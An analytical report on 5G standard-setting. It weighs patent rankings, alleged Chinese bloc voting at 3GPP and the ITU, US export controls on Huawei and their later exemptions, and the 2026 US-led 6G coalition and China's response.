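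### Declared patents

Patent counts usually start from ETSI's database of declared patents. Analysts count patents on the same invention in different countries as one "family". By April 2019, Huawei had 15% of the families declared for 5G and Chinese companies together had 34%, according to Mondaq's *China leads 5G patent race*. IPlytics counted 3,147 Huawei families in a January 2020 study for the German economics ministry. By October 2020, Huawei had 6,372, or 18% of the total, according to Managing IP's *Landscape analysis of 5G patent families*. Qualcomm had 13%, Samsung 11% and Ericsson 5%.

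Huawei's inventions cannot have doubled in nine months. Companies declare patents in batches, often while their applications are still pending. According to LexisNexis' *Who Is Leading the 5G Patent Race?* (2026), some courts have restricted enforcement of patents declared late, so many companies now declare as early as possible. Patently (2025), another patent-data firm, counts 737 patent families first declared for 5G in 2015 and an average of about 12,000 a year from 2020 to 2024.

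Pohlmann's 2023 figures count only patent families with at least one patent granted in Europe or the United States. This excludes applications that may fail and makes it harder for companies to rank highly through purely domestic filings. Between 2015 and 2023, Chinese companies' share of these families rose from 20% to 34%, and South Korean companies' share rose from 11% to 24%. The US share fell from 30% to 19%, and the European share from 29% to 14%. Domestic filings alone therefore don't explain the growth in Chinese patenting.

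ETSI does not check whether a declared patent is essential. Pohlmann cites expert reports from court cases that found 10% to 47% of declared 2G, 3G and 4G patents to be essential. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *The BMWi should not rely on the IPlytics 5G Report*, gives a range of about 3.4% to 21%, based on court decisions and detailed studies, and stresses that the rate differs greatly between companies.

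Such differences could change the ranking. In October 2020 Huawei had declared 6,372 families and Ericsson 1,838. If 3.4% of Huawei's families and 21% of Ericsson's were essential, Huawei would have about 217 essential families and Ericsson 386. These rates are the two extremes of the range, chosen to show how large the error could be, and are not estimates for the two companies.

Attempts to check whether declared patents are essential have not produced agreement. GreyB, a patent research firm, reviewed patents declared by March 2019 and called Huawei the undisputed leader, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *GreyB study*. Bird & Bird ranked Ericsson first and the consultancy PA Consulting ranked Nokia first, according to the same blog's *Huawei, Qualcomm, Samsung, and Ericsson Leading Patent Race*. The US patent office (USPTO) compared six leading companies in four technologies,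 including error correction, in *Patenting activity among leading 5G innovators* (2022). It found no clear leader and questioned claims that any one company or country was winning.

Companies use different patent counts to claim the lead. The German study of January 2020 ranked Huawei first in declared patent families but Samsung first in granted ones, with 1,728, according to 5Gradar's *Samsung tops the 5G patent charts*. Bird & Bird notes that each company then cited the study as proof that it was the leader.

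### One ranking, several leaders

The LexisNexis ranking of January 2026 combines three measures. The first is the number of active, granted patent families that a company has declared for 5G. The second is an index that weights patents by how often later patents cite them and how many countries they cover. The third is the number of technical papers submitted to 3GPP, excluding editorial changes and agenda items. The table also shows the number of leadership posts in late 2025.

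| Company | Rank by patent families | Rank by patent value | Rank by technical papers | Leadership posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Qualcomm | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| LG | 3 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Samsung | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Ericsson | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Huawei leads by patent families and papers, Qualcomm by patent value, and Samsung by posts. Ericsson is second by papers but fifth on both patent measures, while LG is third by patent families but tenth by papers. Huawei is the only company in the top two of all three LexisNexis rankings, though whether it ranks first depends on the measure.

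Huawei's patent rank also depends on the release. Huawei ranks first for Release 15, the first version of 5G. For Release 18, which began the upgrade called 5G-Advanced, LG ranks first and Huawei sixth. Patent offices are still examining applications related to recent releases, so the Release 18 ranking may change.

Ranking companies by licence income gives yet another order. Qualcomm earned about $5.6 billion from patent licensing in its 2024 financial year, Nokia about $2.3 billion, Ericsson about $1.6 billion and Huawei about $630 million. This measure has the advantage that somebody has paid for the patents, but it also depends on whether a company uses its patents mainly to collect fees or to reduce the fees it pays. Huawei says it has paid nearly three times as much in royalties over the years as it has received. That may be changing, as Huawei expects a recent agreement with Qualcomm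 to bring the total value of its licensing deals above $6.9 billion, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei–Qualcomm Patent Deal*.

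## Why were Western governments alarmed, and was the alarm well founded?

American politicians began to worry about Chinese influence over 5G standards around 2018, and within three years Congress had ordered a study of that influence. The alarm was partly justified. Chinese companies now do far more standards work than before, the state encourages and pays them to do it, and there is credible evidence that Huawei pressed other Chinese companies for support at 3GPP. But researchers who looked for widespread manipulation did not find it. The bodies most open to manipulation are those where governments vote.

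### How the alarm spread

Many in Washington already distrusted Huawei as a supplier. In 2012 the House intelligence committee had published a report on the security risks of equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Concern about standards came later, and it began before there was much public evidence. In the year to March 2019, the Senate intelligence committee heard "anecdotal concerns" that China was trying to exert political pressure in the bodies that write 5G standards. Two members, Mark Warner and Marco Rubio, then asked the director of national intelligence for an unclassified report with specific examples (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Rubio Ask Intelligence Community for Public Report Detailing Chinese Participation*, 2019). They wrote that US companies knew too little about the threat to push back against it.

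The choice of polar codes soon became the usual example. IPWatchdog's *Integrity, Quality and Secure IP Rights Are Standard-Essential* (2019) describes China as lining up the votes of its companies and their allies behind Huawei's code. In late 2021 Laura Bate of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which advised Congress on cyber defence, cited the Lenovo affair as a warning. In the version in Defense One's *China Wants to Write the Tech Rules for 5G*, Lenovo voted for Qualcomm's proposal, faced a patriotic backlash and then changed its vote. In fact, the backlash came 18 months after Lenovo had backed polar codes.

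Other accounts place the contest in the wrong organisation. *How the West could win a technological ‘shadow war’ with China* (2020), an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, places it in the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications. A written answer to the Senate Commerce Committee about China's efforts to steer 5G standards also used the ITU as its example of a body where China was taking the lead. But the ITU only sets general performance targets for each mobile generation, as ITIF explains, while companies at 3GPP write the specifications. Evidence about Chinese behaviour at the ITU therefore reveals little about how 5G came to use polar codes.

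Beijing's statements added to the concern. In 2018 China's standards agency and its Academy of Engineering launched the China Standards 2035 project. Dai Hong, a member of the national standards committee, said at the time that unfinished global standards gave China a chance to surpass the world. The Wall Street Journal expected an "ambitious blueprint" in 2021, in an article Electronics India reprinted as *From lightbulbs to 5G, China battles West for control of vital technology*.

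The project was a research exercise. *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (Sheehan and Feldgoise, 2023) reports that the project recommended a stronger role for industry within a state-guided system, and that infighting among officials prevented its proposals from being fully adopted. The policy Beijing published in October 2021 promises more resources for international standards work and sets a target of aligning 85% of Chinese standards with international ones. Sheehan and Feldgoise consider the target unrealistic, but a government planning to replace the international system would be very unlikely to choose it.

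By then Congress had used the defence act for 2021 to tell the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, to commission a study of how Chinese policy affected international standards bodies. Baron and Kanevskaia report testimony by US officials that Huawei's growing number of leadership posts could lead to standards that hurt American companies. In 2022, while NIST was collecting evidence, Schaefer and Pletka wrote a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, *Countering China’s Growing Influence at the International Telecommunication Union*, urging the United States not to let Beijing dominate new technologies by setting their rules.

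### What the Chinese state does

The state plays a much larger role in setting standards in China than in the United States or Europe. Rühlig (2023), in *Transatlantic tech de-risking from China*, writes that recent reforms have changed the Chinese system from "state-controlled" to "state-centric". Since 2018 industry associations have been able to issue their own standards, and the government has cut the number of mandatory national standards by about three-quarters. But committees under government ministries still write the national standards, and private companies employ less than 28% of China's registered standards experts.

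Chinese officials tend to measure success in numbers. Exovera's *A New “Great Game”?* (2022), the study that Congress ordered, reports that the standards agency uses forms to ask Chinese experts how many international standards they have led, how many posts they hold and how many votes they have cast. Such targets reward activity even when it does not improve a standard.

So do the subsidies, which Warner listed among Beijing's tactics in an October 2021 letter (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2021). According to the Wall Street Journal, national and regional authorities pay companies up to one million yuan a year (about $155,000) for leading the development of international standards. Some payments are far smaller. In March 2022, Beijing's Chaoyang district offered at most 30,000 yuan (less than $5,000) for helping to write one.

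ITIF estimates that an engineer's standards work costs around $300,000 a year. The largest stipend would cover about half of that, and the Chaoyang payment less than 2%. Such payments may persuade a small firm to file an extra proposal, but they are trivial for Huawei. The tax breaks, cheap loans and export credits that Huawei has reportedly received matter more, because they help pay for the research behind its proposals.

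The stipends also help explain why foreign participants complain about the quality of Chinese proposals. Sheehan and Feldgoise relay claims that Chinese members file dozens of weak proposals in ITU committees, often just to collect the money. Other members usually reject these quickly, but the volume slows the work, and some US companies have left the committees as a result. The practice is a nuisance, but it does not necessarily break any rules.

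### Who told Chinese companies how to vote?

A more serious accusation is that Chinese delegates at 3GPP had to support Huawei. The best evidence comes from the Wall Street Journal's article, which describes two incidents. In one, at the Reno meeting in 2016, Huawei officials let executives from other Chinese companies know that Huawei expected their support, according to Tong Wen, a Huawei researcher who took part in the campaign for polar codes. "And, of course, they heard," Tong told the newspaper.

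Tong spoke on the record, knew the campaign from the inside and had no obvious reason to make Huawei look overbearing, so Tong's account is strong evidence that Huawei pressured other Chinese companies. It is not evidence that the government pressured them, and it does not show what those companies thought would happen if they refused.

About a year later, a Huawei candidate ran against one from Qualcomm to lead an important 3GPP working group. Before the vote, the chair warned Chinese delegates not to take phones into the voting booths, on the suspicion that they had to prove they had voted for Huawei's candidate. An unnamed person familiar with the vote said Chinese delegates from other companies had confirmed this. Huawei replied that it had acted transparently and within the rules.

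If the account is true, this was worse than the pressure in Reno. A secret ballot lets delegates vote without fear of reprisal, and photographing their ballots would remove that protection. But the only published evidence comes from one anonymous source. 3GPP's later cap on votes would not prevent such pressure, because its voting software counts votes by corporate group, not by country.

Later accounts simplify these incidents. Sheehan and Feldgoise summarise the article as reporting that Chinese participants at two meetings "had to vote for Huawei's proposal". The article describes an expectation of support at Reno but doesn't mention a ballot there, and the other incident concerns an election rather than a proposal. Neither passage mentions an order from Beijing. ITIF similarly interprets the Lenovo founder's call for Chinese companies to unite as a promise to do what the government wanted,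 but the sentence it quotes refers only to companies.

There is better evidence that the state helped companies coordinate. The IMT-2020 (5G) Promotion Group, which Beijing founded in 2013, brought technology companies together with the industry ministry, the science ministry and the national planning commission. According to Rühlig, state institutions there helped the companies agree with one another before international meetings but did not set their priorities. Beijing considered the group a success and set up a similar one for 6G in 2019.

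Rühlig also quotes a Chinese academic who recalls that almost all Chinese companies in Reno "coordinated tacitly" to support polar codes, and who attributes this to nationalism. Tacit coordination suggests that companies knew what others expected and needed no instructions, which would fit both Tong's account and the pattern of signatures in 2016. Even so, Rühlig warns that outsiders often overestimate China's unity, because companies from the same country usually have conflicting interests.

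### Security and patent income

Warner and Rubio also feared that Chinese-backed standards might introduce weaknesses into 5G networks. The engineers who design a technology know its flaws best, so a hostile government could exploit those flaws once the whole world uses the technology. Rühlig notes that many experts in China's defence industry have the same worry about foreign standards.

However, a flaw in a standard is hard to hide because rival companies' engineers examine each proposal. WAPI, a security system that China promoted as an alternative to the one in Wi-Fi, failed to become an international standard partly because China would not publish its algorithm. A hidden flaw is especially unlikely in polar codes, because they correct errors rather than keep anything secret, and Arıkan published their mathematics in full.

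The security of Huawei's equipment is a separate matter from its influence on the standards. A Huawei base station could contain a hidden weakness even if American companies had written the entire standard, so keeping Huawei's ideas out of the specifications would not make its equipment safer.

The economic argument is that patent income funds research, which leads to more patents. Bate warned that this cycle could eventually drive out competitors that care more about security. The mechanism is plausible, but so far it has favoured other companies more than Huawei. Qualcomm, for example, earns about nine times as much as Huawei from patent licences.

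### The New IP proposal

The Chinese state was most openly involved in a proposal called New IP. In September 2019 Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry asked the ITU's standards arm, ITU-T, to consider designing a new system of protocols for future networks. The existing Internet Protocol (IP) gives devices addresses and carries data between them.

*The geopolitics of digital standards* (Teleanu, 2021) describes New IP as more an outline than a finished design. The outline included addresses of varying length, data packets carrying "contracts" that equipment along the route would enforce, and many separate networks joined by gateways. ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, warned that any router could see exactly which user was doing what. Another feature would have let a network under attack send the attacker's network a request to shut off the traffic.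 Critics feared that this feature would allow central control, while Huawei said it was meant to stop attacks that flood a network with traffic.

Many engineers and Western governments also objected to the venue. The IETF normally develops internet protocols, and critics did not want to move that work to the ITU, a body of governments. The ITU's study groups could not agree to take up the questions that Huawei and others proposed. The original plan went no further, although parts of it later reappeared in papers at both organisations.

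Rühlig calls New IP an example of "forum shopping", in which a proposal that fails in one body moves to another, and says that the IETF rejected it before it went to the ITU. Teleanu's dates suggest the opposite order, with the ITU paper in September 2019 and a side meeting at the IETF in November. In either case, the sponsors tried several bodies. Teleanu also notes that a group at ETSI was working on another replacement for IP and attracted far less attention, so some of the alarm was evidently about who had made the proposal.

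New IP is good evidence that the Chinese government will publicly support a design that could make surveillance easier. But the need for consensus stopped the proposal even at the ITU, where China is strongest, so it gives little reason to think such a design can succeed.

### What surveys and interviews found

As part of its work for Congress, NIST asked for public comments on China's role in standards. Fifteen US private-sector organisations replied, most of them industry associations. In *How U.S. Businesses View China’s Growing Influence in Tech Standards* (2021), Sheehan and Feldgoise found that one described an instance of undue Chinese influence and two more asserted that such influence existed. Most of the fifteen did not believe that China was manipulating or breaking the rules.

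The two researchers warn that companies may have kept quiet for fear of a backlash in China or an excessive reaction from Washington, in which case the problem is larger than it looks. But American standards professionals told them in private that manipulation was the exception. This makes it less likely that companies were hiding problems, though people with business in China might be cautious even in private. The sample is small and self-selected. The organisations also came from many industries, so their comments are only indirect evidence about 3GPP.

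*Standardizing the future* (Neaher, Bray and colleagues, 2021), a report from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found no current cause for concern about unfair Chinese influence. It drew on interviews and a count of votes in 39 standards bodies. US members had at least half the votes in 11 of these bodies. 3GPP was one of only two with more Chinese than American members; 19% of its members were Chinese and 13% were American.

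The count uses a company's headquarters as a proxy for its nationality. It shows how many votes each country's members have but not how they cast them, so it could not reveal bloc voting. The interviews could have revealed it, but many of the experts belonged to standards organisations, which have reputations to protect. The law-enforcement specialists were more worried. The council published the study with the American Edge Project, a coalition that promotes American innovators, and the study's main recommendation was that the US government invest more in American technology.

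ITIF relied mainly on published data and concluded that patents, posts and papers gave no reason to panic. It considered coordinated voting a crucial concern but relatively rare at 3GPP, which holds few formal technical votes. The rarity of votes is only partly reassuring, because companies can also be pressed to sign a proposal or drop an objection long before a vote. ITIF adds, without giving a source, that the dispute over polar codes significantly harmed Huawei's reputation, which would mean that pressure can hurt a company even when it succeeds.

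Teleanu's study, published by DiploFoundation and the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, draws on 27 anonymous interviews with diplomats, engineers, academics and staff of standards bodies. Its findings about Chinese tactics are mixed. Some Chinese proposals were poor, but their quality had improved, and companies from other countries also shopped around for a favourable forum. American participants had once complained similarly about European bloc voting. Teleanu tried to interview Chinese participants but could not, so the study lacks accounts from the people best placed to describe pressure from Beijing or Huawei.

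In August 2022, Exovera, a subsidiary of a US defence contractor, published a study for NIST. Exovera reported that the vast majority of industry experts thought ISO and IEC rules were strong enough to stop any one country from gaining outsized influence. It judged that anxiety about China's growing role in some bodies "may be overblown", but still recommended close monitoring of committees on new technologies. The exception was ITU-T, where industry associations and think tanks saw the most Chinese state influence.

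The evidence behind these judgements is uneven. Exovera could count Chinese papers and posts at the ITU, but it had to rely largely on expert opinion for ISO, which does not publish the nationality of the people who write its standards. The agreement among the five studies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they drew on many of the same kinds of people, few of whom could know what Chinese companies said to one another.

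### More activity, more influence, broken rules or worse standards?

The alarm combines four claims: that China participates more, that it has more influence, that it breaks the rules, and that standards get worse. Nobody disputes that participation has grown. The other three claims need separate evidence, because a company can file thousands of papers without persuading anyone, and one that does persuade others may have followed the rules.

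Chinese influence has also grown, but unevenly. Chinese companies hold about a third of 3GPP's leadership posts and about a third of declared 5G patents. In 2019 and 2020, half of the standards published by ISO and IEC working groups with a Chinese secretariat had Chinese backing, compared with about a quarter overall, according to figures Rühlig cites. Holding the secretariat may have helped Chinese proposals, or China may have sought that role in fields where it already had the most to propose. At ITU-T, Chinese organisations submitted 54% of the papers in 2021, up from 29% in 2012, but many companies ignore ITU-T standards, so shaping them does not always affect products.

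Evidence of rule-breaking is limited to a few incidents, some of them poorly documented. Asking other companies for support is normal in standards work, and Teleanu's interviewees regarded coalitions as part of the process, but demanding proof of how a company voted in a secret ballot is not normal. A company that supports a proposal because it fears punishment is an intermediate case, and outsiders cannot easily distinguish it from a voluntary ally. Lenovo could still refuse its support in Lisbon in 2016, but refusing probably became harder after the public attacks of 2018.

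The weakest claim is that Chinese pressure has produced worse standards. Polar codes are the obvious test at 3GPP, and companies from all sides have agreed to keep them for 6G. New IP and WAPI, which had more serious technical or political problems, both failed. Most standards are voluntary, so companies can refuse to use a bad one even after a committee approves it.

Harm is more likely where customers have less choice. World Trade Organization rules direct countries to base their technical regulations on international standards. Sheehan and Feldgoise point out that China could get a domestic design approved at ITU-T and then require it at home, disadvantaging foreign companies while appearing to follow the rules.

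Chinese standards can also spread without going through any committee. Rühlig considers this the most worrying development and cites railways in Indonesia, Nigeria and Laos that Chinese firms built to Chinese standards, sometimes with Chinese loans. The buyers may then depend on Chinese suppliers for decades. Sheehan and Feldgoise found few documented cases beyond railways, so it is unclear how common the practice is.

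### Why bodies where governments vote are more exposed

Rühlig argues that national coordination works better in bodies without a "one country, one vote" rule. A large economy can send many companies to 3GPP, but when ITU member states vote, China has one vote like any other country.

Despite that advantage, Chinese members are still far short of a majority at 3GPP, so a proposal also needs the support of foreign companies that must build or buy products that follow the standard. Beijing has more to offer governments than it has to offer these companies. Sheehan and Feldgoise observe that reports of Chinese bloc voting tend to come from bodies with government members, and Neaher and colleagues note that at the ITU China relies on countries that benefit from its investment. A government with no domestic telecommunications industry loses little by trading its vote for a loan or a railway. 3GPP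 has few members from such countries. Of the 710 members ITIF counted in 2021, two were from Africa and 18 from the Middle East.

Industry opposition is also weaker at the ITU. Western companies have reduced their work at ITU-T, according to Teleanu, and Chinese companies have filled the gap. Under the faster of its two approval procedures, a recommendation passes if nobody comments on it before a deadline, so a weak proposal can succeed because no one with an interest in the subject has read it. However, Exovera found that the United States could still gather allies and block undesirable proposals at the ITU when it chose to, so it has less reason for pessimism than these figures suggest.

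A 2025 vote shows how the two organisations differ. The ITU's council was choosing a host for the next World Radiocommunication Conference, which revises the treaty on radio frequencies and satellite orbits. The Trump administration made a late bid, but Shanghai won by 25 votes to 17, with five abstentions and one invalid vote. Communications Daily's *US Expected to Seek Reversal of Vote* (2025) reports claims by industry observers that China used "heavy-handed" tactics to stop the debate and filmed the vote, apparently against ITU rules. The filming claim resembles the one about phones at 3GPP, and the sources are again anonymous.

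When the Washington Examiner's *The US-China tech battle no one is talking about* (June 2026) warned readers about the conference, Shanghai was still due to host it in 2027. Shanghai had won 25 votes in the ITU council, 60% of those cast for or against, which was enough there but well short of the 71% that 3GPP requires. But the council was choosing a venue, not a technical standard. China needed consensus when New IP came before the ITU's study groups, and could not get it.

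## What have Western governments' own measures done to standards work?

In May 2019 the US government put Huawei on the Entity List, its list of organisations to which exports of US technology need a licence. The listing was meant to cut Huawei off from American suppliers, but it also left American engineers unsure what they could say to Huawei's engineers in a standards meeting. For a few months at least, it disrupted the informal talks on which 3GPP depends. The government then spent five years writing exemptions to undo the damage. There is no documented case of the listing, or any later Western measure, changing a technical decision at 3GPP.

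### When a conversation counts as an export

US export rules cover technical information as well as goods. IEEE (2019) warned its members that they could transfer such information in an email or a conversation, inside or outside the United States, and that violations could lead to large fines or prison. An American engineer who described an unpublished design to a Huawei colleague over coffee might therefore have needed a licence.

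The rules exempt information freely available to the public. Most of 3GPP's formal papers qualify, but private drafts and informal conversations are harder to classify.

Four days after the listing, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2019), issued a temporary licence of about 90 days. Among other things, it let companies work with Huawei as far as necessary to develop 5G standards in a recognised international body. IETF LLC (2019), the company that administers the IETF, told participants that the licence specifically mentioned 5G-related work at the IETF. The licence did not cover work on other technologies, which had to rely on the exception for public information.

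### The statements by IEEE and 3GPP

IEEE, a New York corporation, reacted first and most strictly. Its statement of 22 May 2019 barred people employed or sponsored by Huawei from non-public technical discussions. They also could not see other people's submissions to IEEE journals before acceptance, so they could no longer do ordinary peer review.

Chinese scientists protested strongly. IEEE lifted the limits on editing and peer review after the US government clarified that export controls did not apply to its publications, according to South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees* (2019). IEEE's replacement statement, dated 2 June, distinguished between Huawei and its employees and dropped the explicit ban on non-public technical discussions at planning and leadership meetings. But Huawei employees could join technical discussions by email only if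 the list was open or had a public archive, and IEEE told members to ask their own lawyers about private conversations.

The peer-review ban applied to journals and conferences. IEEE's standards arm, which develops Wi-Fi, had separate rules, based on its standards meetings being open to anyone who pays the fee or otherwise meets its criteria for taking part. The episode is therefore poor evidence that the Entity List forced Huawei out of Wi-Fi standards.

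On 3 June, 3GPP issued its own statement on dealing with listed companies. Baron and Kanevskaia report that both organisations revoked or reversed their statements after their members objected.

### What happened in the corridors

The best evidence of disruption comes from 3GPP's radio plenary in Newport Beach, California, in June 2019. *5G Standards Group Struggles to Balance Tech with Politics* (Dano, 2019) quotes Mike Thelander of Signals Research Group, an analyst who has followed 3GPP for years. Thelander reported that companies had made their own rules about how delegates from Huawei and US firms could interact, and that these delegates had stopped having their usual talks in hallways and at the back of the room.

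Dano also cites a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that companies including Intel, Qualcomm and InterDigital had generally told their staff to avoid informal conversations with Huawei employees. A Western network operator told Thelander that Huawei also limited contact, refusing any with the operator's American employees and not wanting calls with their non-American colleagues while they were in the United States. Thelander thought Huawei wanted to avoid further legal trouble but did not rule out "a bit of spite".

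These restrictions affected the part of the process that produces compromises. If they had applied in 2016, Qualcomm and Huawei would have found it much harder to agree on how to divide the 5G codes.

The formal meeting continued, however. Delegates agreed to start work on several technologies for Release 17, including 5G for cars and industrial equipment, and a 3GPP spokesman called its approach "business-as-usual". But Adrian Scrase, who led 3GPP's support staff, told the Financial Times that the situation could have a dramatic impact on future standards if it continued, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies called the risk of 3GPP breaking down "pretty high". 3GPP did not break down, and Huawei was still submitting more 5G papers than any other company in 2023.

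### From temporary licence to exemption

In June 2019 a group of industry consortia asked the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, to state clearly that open, consensus-based standards work was exempt from the Entity List, according to the law firm Gesmer Updegrove (2019). In August the department instead tightened its position by removing the standards clause from the temporary licence, as the legal note *US Commerce Department Authorizes the Release of Technology to Huawei* explains. It also published guidance on what the Entity List prohibited.

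BIS's *General Advisory Opinion Concerning Prohibited Activities in the Standards Setting or Development* allowed Americans to attend meetings with Huawei but required a licence if they disclosed controlled US technology that was not public. Its examples included taking part in a closed working group where members exchanged such technology, uploading it to a private document store, and circulating a draft without intending to publish the contents. BIS said it could not list every type of exchange, so engineers had to judge, paper by paper and sometimes sentence by sentence, whether the information was public or would become so.

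This lasted for ten months. The department then relaxed the rules in three steps:

| Date | Companies covered | What US participants could share without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Huawei and 68 affiliates | What was necessary to develop 5G standards |
| August 2019 | Huawei and its listed affiliates | Only information outside the export rules, such as public documents |
| June 2020 | Huawei and 114 affiliates | Technology under the lightest controls, for developing or revising a standard |
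| September 2022 | All companies on the Entity List | Also software under light controls and, in certain cases, some encryption |
| July 2024 | No list needed, because the rules no longer apply | Certain technology and software, if the standard is or will be published |

In *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020), BIS came close to admitting that the restrictions had hurt the American side. It wrote that Huawei was still taking part in important standards bodies, and that US companies had to be able to work there so that others would fully consider their proposals. The rule covered only bodies that meet the US government's definition of a voluntary consensus standards body, and it withdrew the guidance of August 2019.

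Uncertainty remained after the 2020 exemption because it left out software and did not help American companies in meetings attended by listed companies other than Huawei. Industry comments about these gaps led to a second rule, according to *Commerce Revises Export Rules on Entity List Companies*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The new rule, BIS's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022), also made clear that a broad range of activities around a standard qualified. It covers encryption, which engineers can hardly avoid discussing when they write a security standard.

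The third rule, BIS's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (2024), takes certain releases out of the export regulations if the standard is published or the participants intend it to be, as Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department, BIS Issues New Rule To Help Safeguard U.S. Role* (2024) explains. A group that plans to keep its standard private cannot use this exemption. The first two rules waived the need for a licence but left the technology under the regulations, with duties such as record-keeping.

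It is hard to tell how far US companies held back after the summer of 2019, partly because 3GPP's records would not show a company's decision not to share an idea. Brown confirms that US companies had to work with the government to make sure they could legally take part alongside Huawei, which must have taken time and added legal fees. But the evidence that they avoided Huawei comes from one analyst and some anonymous sources, all speaking within a few weeks of the listing.

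Baron and Kanevskaia argue that excluding some companies conflicts with the principle that standards bodies are open to all, and could eventually split those bodies. They add that some US measures against Chinese influence can themselves look like government interference in private standards bodies, which is much the same complaint the US government makes about China.

### The European and American strategies

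Western governments have also tried to strengthen their own position in standards work. In its February 2022 standardisation strategy, the European Commission called for more European leadership in global standards and criticised ETSI for giving some multinationals more votes than bodies representing whole groups of stakeholders. In response, the EU adopted a regulation in December 2022 that allows only national standards bodies to take the main decisions on European standards that the Commission requests. This reduces the power of large foreign companies, including American ones, over those standards, but it does not change how 3GPP makes decisions.

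BIS lists the four objectives of the May 2023 US strategy as investment, participation, workforce, and integrity and inclusivity. NIST published an implementation plan in July 2024, the same month that the third export exemption removed an obstacle to the participation the strategy was supposed to encourage.

Training and funding will take a long time to affect 3GPP's leadership, since an engineer who started attending in 2023 would not have as much experience as the average chair until about 2036. Brown favoured this kind of support in 2020 but warned against the government directing American companies' standards work. Other governments might respond by becoming more involved themselves, which could fragment global standards.

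### The 6G coalition

The Trump administration has since brought governments together much earlier in the process for 6G than it did for 5G. On 27 July 2026 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency for telecoms policy, launched a joint 6G initiative. NTIA (2026) says the initiative advances the goals of President Trump's December 2025 memorandum on "Winning the 6G Race".

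Twenty-five governments, including those of Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Finland and Sweden, signed the coalition's founding document, NTIA's *Call to Action for 6G Leadership and Security* (2026). The document never mentions China, but it warns of "high-risk" infrastructure and calls for "like-minded nations" to shape the future of wireless communications. India joined in September, according to The Pioneer's *India joins US-led initiative to develop secure 6G networks* (2026). The coalition now includes governments from the home countries or regions of every 3GPP partner except China's, or six of the seven.

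The commitments are modest. Within a month, each government was to name contacts and start a list of relevant companies and academics. Within three months, they were to consult industry and compare findings, and within six, to discuss how to support secure supply chains. They plan to meet in person in 2027 to review progress. Working with industry to shape global 6G standards comes near the end, among further steps they might explore.

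Under the text, governments should also avoid duplicating the work of industry-led bodies such as 3GPP, where each government remains free to take its own position. ATIS, the American partner in 3GPP, welcomed what it called continued reliance on such bodies. IEEE ComSoc's *How NTIA "Call to Action for 6G Leadership and Security" might influence* concludes that the coalition sets no standards and can affect them only indirectly, for example through the positions that US companies take to 3GPP.

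The non-Chinese members of 3GPP held about 76% of the votes in 2021, enough to pass any proposal if they had all voted together. But most members are companies, which have not signed the document and would gain little from voting against a technology that suits them. The coalition also includes countries whose network operators supported Huawei's code in 2016.

The initiative may have more influence over which equipment countries buy. In October 2026 the deputy commerce secretary, Paul Dabbar, said that allies had to coordinate on 6G equipment (Keith, 2026, *Commerce Official Dabbar Says Allies Must Coordinate on 6G Equipment*). According to the article, shared standards could help American and allied suppliers reach a larger market. 3GPP's global standard also gives suppliers that benefit, and a separate allied standard would give them a smaller market.

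### China's response

Chinese state media described the coalition as a repeat of the campaign against Huawei. China News Service's *5G没拦住中国，美国又想在6G上使绊* (2026) ("They couldn't stop China on 5G, now the US wants to trip it up on 6G") says that China has filed 40.3% of the world's 6G patent applications. Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, told the agency that the United States would find it very hard to develop 6G without Chinese patents. Application counts are a weak measure of technical strength, but Pan could still be right if the common standard uses Chinese inventions, whoever sells the equipment.

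*Competition in the age of 6G* (Lan, 2026), published in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, argues that the coalition's members have different commercial interests and no integrated industry, and that many developing countries do not want to choose sides. It also argues that no small coalition can dictate 6G standards by itself. That is correct under 3GPP's rules, and it applies equally to China.

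A more official response followed on 24 November, when China's 6G promotion group, the successor to the group that brought companies together for 5G, published a declaration with international organisations and with Chinese and foreign companies. Jin (2026) prints the text in *“全球6G发展理念宣言”发布* ("Declaration on global 6G development released"). It calls for a single global 6G standard developed within the ITU, 3GPP and similar bodies, and for security trust based on "technical evidence and facts". The call for trust based on evidence is probably aimed at Western rules that exclude suppliers because of their nationality. China has good reason to defend 3GPP, because its companies are well represented there.

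### The Shanghai conference and the risk of a split

Concern in Washington has shifted to the World Radiocommunication Conference, which will be held in Shanghai in October and November 2027. IANS's *US senators warn of China threat to 6G* (2026) reports on a letter from Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. In the letter, dated 29 September and released in October, the senators warn that China will have a "homefield advantage" in shaping spectrum rules and technology standards in favour of companies such as Huawei.

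The conference will decide on frequencies that matter a great deal for 6G, but it does not choose codes or other parts of the 3GPP specifications. The senators' most concrete complaint was that their own government had not yet appointed a head for the US delegation. They asked for one before regional talks opened in Bogotá on 30 November. The government had replaced its delegation head at short notice before the 2023 conference, and former delegates told the senators that this had left less time to build alliances.

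Some analysts also expect 6G to split. Tomás (2026), in *6G standards face fragmentation risk amid spectrum and AI disputes, Téral says*, reports such a warning, but the disputes the article mentions are over spectrum, AI and network architecture, which companies can disagree about without government involvement. Mobile standards have split before. Dano recalls that the United States widely used a different technology from Europe's in 2G and 3G, that China funded its own 3G standard, and that the industry united behind a single standard only with 4G.

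Governments on both sides still want industry-led global bodies to write the 6G specifications, so a divided equipment market looks more likely than two sets of specifications. American and Chinese networks could follow the same standard while each country bans the other's suppliers.

The decisions since 2019 also show little sign of government pressure. 3GPP kept polar codes for 6G while Huawei was on the Entity List, and American and Chinese companies jointly signed a proposal on data codes. If US measures had an effect, it was probably to keep delegates from discussing possible compromises in 2019. The 6G coalition is too new to judge, since most of the specifications it might influence have not been written yet.

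### Did Western surveillance interests leave networks less secure?

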